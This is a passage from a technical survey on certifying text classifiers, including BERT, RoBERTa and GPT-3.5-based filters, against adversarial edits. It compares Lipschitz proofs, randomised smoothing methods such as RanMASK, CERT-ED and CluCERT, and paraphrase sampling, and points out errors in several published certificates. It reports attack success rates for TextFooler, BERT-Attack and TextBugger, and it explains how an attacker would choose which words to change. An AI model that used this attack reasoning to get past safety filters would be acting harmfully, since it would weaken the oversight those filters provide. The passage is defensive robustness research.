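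*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with a proved Lipschitz constant of 1 for changes to the query while the context stays the same. The constant for changes to the context is finite but not fixed at 1. A typo usually changes both the query and the context, since each token is also context for the others.

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) keeps the standard BERT design but adds a training penalty on how strongly attention responds to its inputs. The table shows accuracy on IMDB and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The last three columns show results under attack on 1,000 texts per dataset.

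| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

The improvement is large, and training takes hardly any longer than usual. But these figures all measure accuracy under attack, as do those Bouri and colleagues reported for S-GBT. The proof for ART only limits how far the outputs of one attention layer can move when its input vectors change.

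They also report a "certified accuracy" of 99.4% on IMDB for changes of size 0.1 to the word vectors. This is higher than the model's ordinary accuracy because it counts every stable prediction, including wrong ones. The figure doesn't prove that those predictions are stable, because the calculation only approximates the model's sensitivity. The formula also limits only the change in the winning class's score. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first can fall to 1.4, a change smaller than its lead of 1, while the second rises to 1.6 and becomes the predicted class.

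### Typos, paraphrases and "not"

An edit-distance certificate suits typing errors because it covers every possible error up to a fixed number of edits, including errors that no list of common typos contains. It does little for paraphrases. "Am I speaking with a person?" is 12 characters longer than "Are you a robot?", so they are at least 12 edits apart. On Fake-News, where LipsLev certified the most, only 4.3% of articles had a certificate for ten edits, even by the published formula.

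One certificate can cover texts that should get different labels. Deleting "not" and the space after it takes four edits, and LipsLev reports certificates of at least four edits for 38.5% of the Fake-News articles. Changing "now funny" to "not funny" in a film review takes one edit. If a valid certificate covers both versions and their correct labels differ, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them.

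## Randomised smoothing of the whole pipeline

Bound propagation and Lipschitz proofs require the network's weights, and no one has used either to certify a whole pretrained sentence encoder. Randomised smoothing only requires running the classifier. The developer makes many copies of a text, randomly removes some words from each, classifies every copy with the full system, and returns the class predicted most often. Researchers call this procedure the smoothed classifier, and the system that classifies each copy the base classifier.

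An attacker who changes a few words affects only the copies that still contain those words, so the attack cannot overturn a large enough majority. The tokeniser, encoder and head all run on every copy, so the certificate covers the whole pipeline. Because the developer estimates the vote from a sample, the certificate has a small, stated probability of being wrong.

### How many votes a changed word can affect

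*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, a method that replaces a random share of the words with the placeholder that BERT-type models learn to fill in during pretraining.

Suppose a message has 40 words and each copy shows four of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement appears in 10% of the copies. The other 90% are identical to copies of the original message, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, the votes for all the affected copies move from the right class c to another class, and c's share of the votes falls from p to p − 0.1.

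For a text of h words with k visible in each copy, the share of copies that d replaced words can affect is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. Class c keeps its majority if p − Δ > 0.5. The table applies this to the 40-word message.

| Words replaced | Copies unaffected | Votes c needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.8% | over 69.2% |
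| 3 | 72.3% | over 77.7% |
| 4 | 64.5% | over 85.5% |
| 5 | 57.3% | over 92.7% |
| 6 | 50.7% | over 99.3% |
| 7 | 44.8% | impossible |

There are only 91,390 ways to choose four words from 40, so a developer could run all the resulting copies in about a minute and a half at the 1,000 texts a second assumed earlier, and the certificate would then be certain. A 230-word review with 23 visible words has about 10³¹ possible copies, so the developer has to sample for longer texts.

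Suppose 4,750 of 5,000 random copies vote for c. The true share might be slightly below 95%, so the developer uses the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a lower limit, the share at which 4,750 or more votes would occur only 5% of the time. This limit is about 94.5%, which exceeds 92.7%, so the message has a certificate for any five replaced words. There is at most a 5% chance that the sample put the limit above the true share.

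Lowering the 5% failure probability, which seems high for a safety filter, takes little extra work. With the same votes and a failure probability of one in a million, the limit falls only to about 93.4%, still enough for five words.

### Two problems with RanMASK's certificates

Zeng and colleagues use a condition that is easier to meet. They multiply Δ by β, the share of affected copies that voted for c before the change. The other affected copies contain a changed word but never voted for c, so c can't lose their votes. This is valid if β is calculated for the words the attacker changes. But they average β over random positions, find that the average is close to p, and use p in place of β.

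An attacker wouldn't choose positions at random. Suppose a message has 20 words, each copy shows one, and the base classifier votes for c on 14 of the words, so p = 0.7. Replacing five words affects a quarter of the copies, and the condition gives 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.525, which certifies five replacements. But if the attacker replaces five of the 14 words that support c, c may be left with nine of the 20 votes, and the true limit is three replacements.

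The published figures also appear to be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that at least half the AG-News articles have a certificate for one replaced word when RanMASK hides 40% of the words. At that rate, about 60% of the copies contain the replaced word, and the 40% that hide it can't form the majority a certificate needs. The printed algorithm seems to return the first number of replacements that fails the test instead of the last one that passes. A later replication, described below, found medians of two, four and four words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, each one less than the original three, five and five.

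The headline results of five words on AG-News and two on SST-2 should therefore probably be four and one, even before correcting β. *MaskPure* (2024) follows a similar procedure and reports a median of one word when it masks only 10% of the text, so it may have the same error.

### Deleting words to cover insertions

RanMASK's certificates don't cover inserted words. An extra word makes every masked copy one position longer, so none matches a masked copy of the original. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solves this by deleting words without leaving a placeholder. A copy of the longer text with the inserted word deleted can then match a copy of the original.

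Their method deletes each word independently with probability q. If an attacker replaces r words, all r are missing from a copy with probability qʳ. The leading class can lose at most a share 1 − qʳ of the votes, and the runner-up can gain at most the same share, so the lead has to exceed

2(1 − qʳ).

Huang and colleagues prove that this is also enough for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With q = 0.9, a certificate for one edit requires a lead of 20 percentage points, a certificate for three requires 54, and a certificate for six requires 94. Seven edits would require a lead of more than 100 points, so no text can have a certificate for seven edits at this deletion rate.

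Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the base classifier, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), on texts with randomly deleted words. For each test text, they used 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to calculate the certificate, with a failure probability of 5%. An edit here changes one whole word. The median is the number of edits for which at least half of the test texts have a certificate.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Median edits, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 99% deleted | Median edits, 99% deleted |
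|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.84% | 91.72% | 3 | 25.05% | 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 68.02% | 6 |
| Spam e-mails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 84.19% | 25 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 86.89% | 19 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 93.18% | 5 | 85.81% | 16 |

Long texts can lose most of their words and still be easy to classify. At a 90% deletion rate, spam detection loses only 0.2 points of accuracy and reaches the highest median the formula allows. AG-News articles are much shorter. At a 99% deletion rate, about two thirds of their copies contain no words, and on those copies the classifier can only guess among four topics. IMDB reviews are long, but their sentiment may depend on a few words that most copies lack.

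These certificates are much stronger than the Lipschitz ones. LipsLev certified 38.8% of AG-News articles against one character edit, using a formula with a gap for insertions and deletions. CERT-ED certifies at least half of the articles against three word edits, and one word edit covers any number of typos within that word. On four of the five datasets, CERT-ED also beats RanMASK in accuracy and the number of texts covered. On satirical news, its certificates cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts at the same accuracy. RanMASK does better on AG-News, perhaps because its placeholders preserve the length of short articles and the positions of their words.

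A fixed deletion rate has to suit both short and long texts. *AdaptDel* raises the rate with length. If the average text has 200 words and the minimum rate is 90%, its formula leaves about 20 words in each copy of any longer text. An 800-word text then loses 97.5% of its words, and the largest possible certificate for replacements rises from six to 27. The proof is more complicated because an insertion or deletion now changes the rate as well as the text. Compared with the earlier methods, *AdaptDel* increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% across four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

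### Using the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its answer after a single typo, so the service has to classify many altered copies of every message and take a vote. At 1,000 texts a second, classifying the 5,000 copies in CERT-ED's procedure takes five seconds per message, compared with a thousandth of a second for an ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues estimate that certification took 250 hours on A100 GPUs across all their experiments.

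The vote on an edited message also uses only a random sample of the possible copies. In the 40-word example, five replacements could reduce the share for c from 94.5% to about 51.7%. The certificate would still be correct, because c would have a majority among all possible copies, but a vote of 1,000 random copies would pick the wrong class about 14% of the time. A developer could make this error less likely by requiring a larger lead before issuing a certificate, or by using more copies in the vote.

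In return, the user has less to trust than with a head-only certificate. They don't have to check that the tokeniser splits words correctly or that a table of 30 directions matches an old box, because the copies pass through whatever system is running. The proof requires only that the system give identical copies the same chance of each result. The padding error described earlier could violate this, because it makes a message's embedding depend on the other messages in its batch. The user also has to trust the random number generator and the program that deletes words and counts votes.

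If an attacker has altered an incoming message, the certificate calculated on it also covers the original, provided the original is within the certified number of edits. In one example from Huang and colleagues' paper, an attack inserted two words into a spam e-mail, and the altered version received a certificate for three edits. The original is two edits away, so the smoothed classifier gives it the same class. Certificates based on one-way synonym lists lack this property.

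None of these results uses a frozen encoder. The theorem would apply to one without changes, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was not trained to embed texts with 90% of their words missing, and its votes would probably be more divided than RoBERTa's. A developer could retrain only the head on embeddings of shortened texts. This would keep the encoder frozen but require many more encoder runs during training, and the certificates might still be weaker.

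Short questions are harder to certify. Replacing one word of the four in "Are you a robot?" can turn it into "Are you a dentist?". As with character edits, a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a certificate that covers both. The masking formula also makes a certificate for a one-word edit very hard to get. With one word visible in each copy, there are four possible copies, and the votes on all four have to be "asks about identity", even on the copy that shows only "a".

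### Smoothing over synonyms

An attacker restricted to synonyms cannot use "dentist". *SAFER* (2020) applied smoothing to synonym substitutions, a method that needs only the model's outputs, and reported certificates for BERT on film and product reviews. Like the deterministic synonym proofs, these certificates depend on a synonym list chosen in advance.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to large language models that the developer can use only through a paid interface. First, a language model ranks the words of a text by importance, and the method keeps the most important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing a random selection of words in each with synonyms, mainly from WordNet. A pretrained BERT model embeds the copies, a clustering algorithm groups similar embeddings, and only the copies in the largest group count in the vote.

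With GPT-3.5 as the base classifier and a failure probability of 5%, the average certificate was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG-News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.16. Without clustering, the averages were still 1.51 on SST-2 and 3.38 on AG-News, so clustering accounts for little of the improvement.

The proof does not support these figures as guarantees. It appears in the appendices of an earlier version, *CluCERT* (2025), and assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the method replaces every word that differs between them. This assumption fails when replacements come from a synonym list, because they depend on the original word. In the paper's own example, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in a comment about an airline changes the model's answer from positive to mixed. After replacement, copies of the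 first comment might contain "considerate" where copies of the second contain "civil". The method would avoid this problem if it chose each replacement using only the surrounding words, with no information about the original word.

The clustering step causes a larger problem. Suppose the model labels a group of 520 of the 1,000 copies "positive" and a group of the other 480 "mixed". "Positive" has only 52% of the votes, which would normally justify almost no certificate. After filtering, only the 520 copies vote, so "positive" wins unanimously. But if a changed word moves 30 copies to the other group, that group becomes the largest and "mixed" wins unanimously. The proof limits how many copies a change can affect, but not how much the filtered vote can change.

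Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that clustering always lengthens the certificate. The theorem assumes that clustering increases the correct class's share of the votes and reduces every other class's share, which is what has to be proved. Even under that assumption, the increase in the certificate's length may round down to zero words.

Two other steps weaken the guarantee. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the original might lead the language model to keep different words. The method also replaces a worst-case quantity with the observed vote share, much as RanMASK does with β. The averages may still be useful for comparing models, but a developer shouldn't promise users that any one or two synonym swaps are safe.

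### Testing on sampled paraphrases

A free paraphrase can change nearly every word, so a certificate that covers only a few edits does not apply to it. Developers can instead draw paraphrases at random and measure how often the system gets them wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent draws is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 draws without an error, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. One error in 3,000 would raise this upper bound to about 0.16%.

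This tests the tokeniser, encoder and head together and requires no verified region. Classifying the 3,000 paraphrases takes three seconds at 1,000 texts a second, but someone also has to check whether the original label is still right for each one. That would take more than eight hours at ten seconds each. The two people who checked Vicuna's rewordings also often disagreed.

The draws also have to be independent. Casadio and colleagues' 4,651 Vicuna rewordings of medical questions come from only 989 originals. If the system tends to get a question's rewordings all right or all wrong, they provide little more information than 989 separate draws. With no errors, the limit would then be about 0.3% instead of 0.06%.

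Even a perfect result applies only to the distribution that produced the paraphrases. Vicuna's rewordings may differ from those of actual users, and an attacker can search for the worst wording. The ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 60 million versions. If 3,000 versions drawn at random contain no errors, up to 60,000 of the 60 million could still be wrong, and an attacker needs only one. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it samples randomly altered copies of a single text, and any nearby text shares most of those copies. Because of this overlap, its guarantee covers every nearby text, including the worst case.

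Developers could also check the containment condition on sampled paraphrases and then apply the head proof. They would draw 3,000 paraphrases, embed them and check whether they all land in the verified region S. If they do, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of paraphrases fall outside S, and the proof guarantees the right class for the rest. Testing the system directly would support the same conclusion with the same number of encoder runs.

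On the same sample, the direct test never gives a worse limit than the containment test, because every paraphrase that the head gets wrong lies outside S. It can give a better one, because the head may classify many paraphrases outside S correctly. In Casadio and colleagues' chatbot data, 78% of the variants fell outside the proven boxes, but the trained head missed only about 6% of the variants of its test questions. A developer relying on containment could therefore guarantee little about a filter that classifies most variants correctly.

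One advantage of the containment test is that its result doesn't depend on the head. If the developer fixes S before drawing the sample, the same error limit applies to every head verified on S, including heads trained later. Testing 100 heads directly on the same 3,000 paraphrases makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck. To have 95% confidence in all the heads that pass, the developer would have to raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.25%. Most developers would find it easier to accept the higher limit than to find a region that contains nearly every paraphrase and on which every head can be verified.
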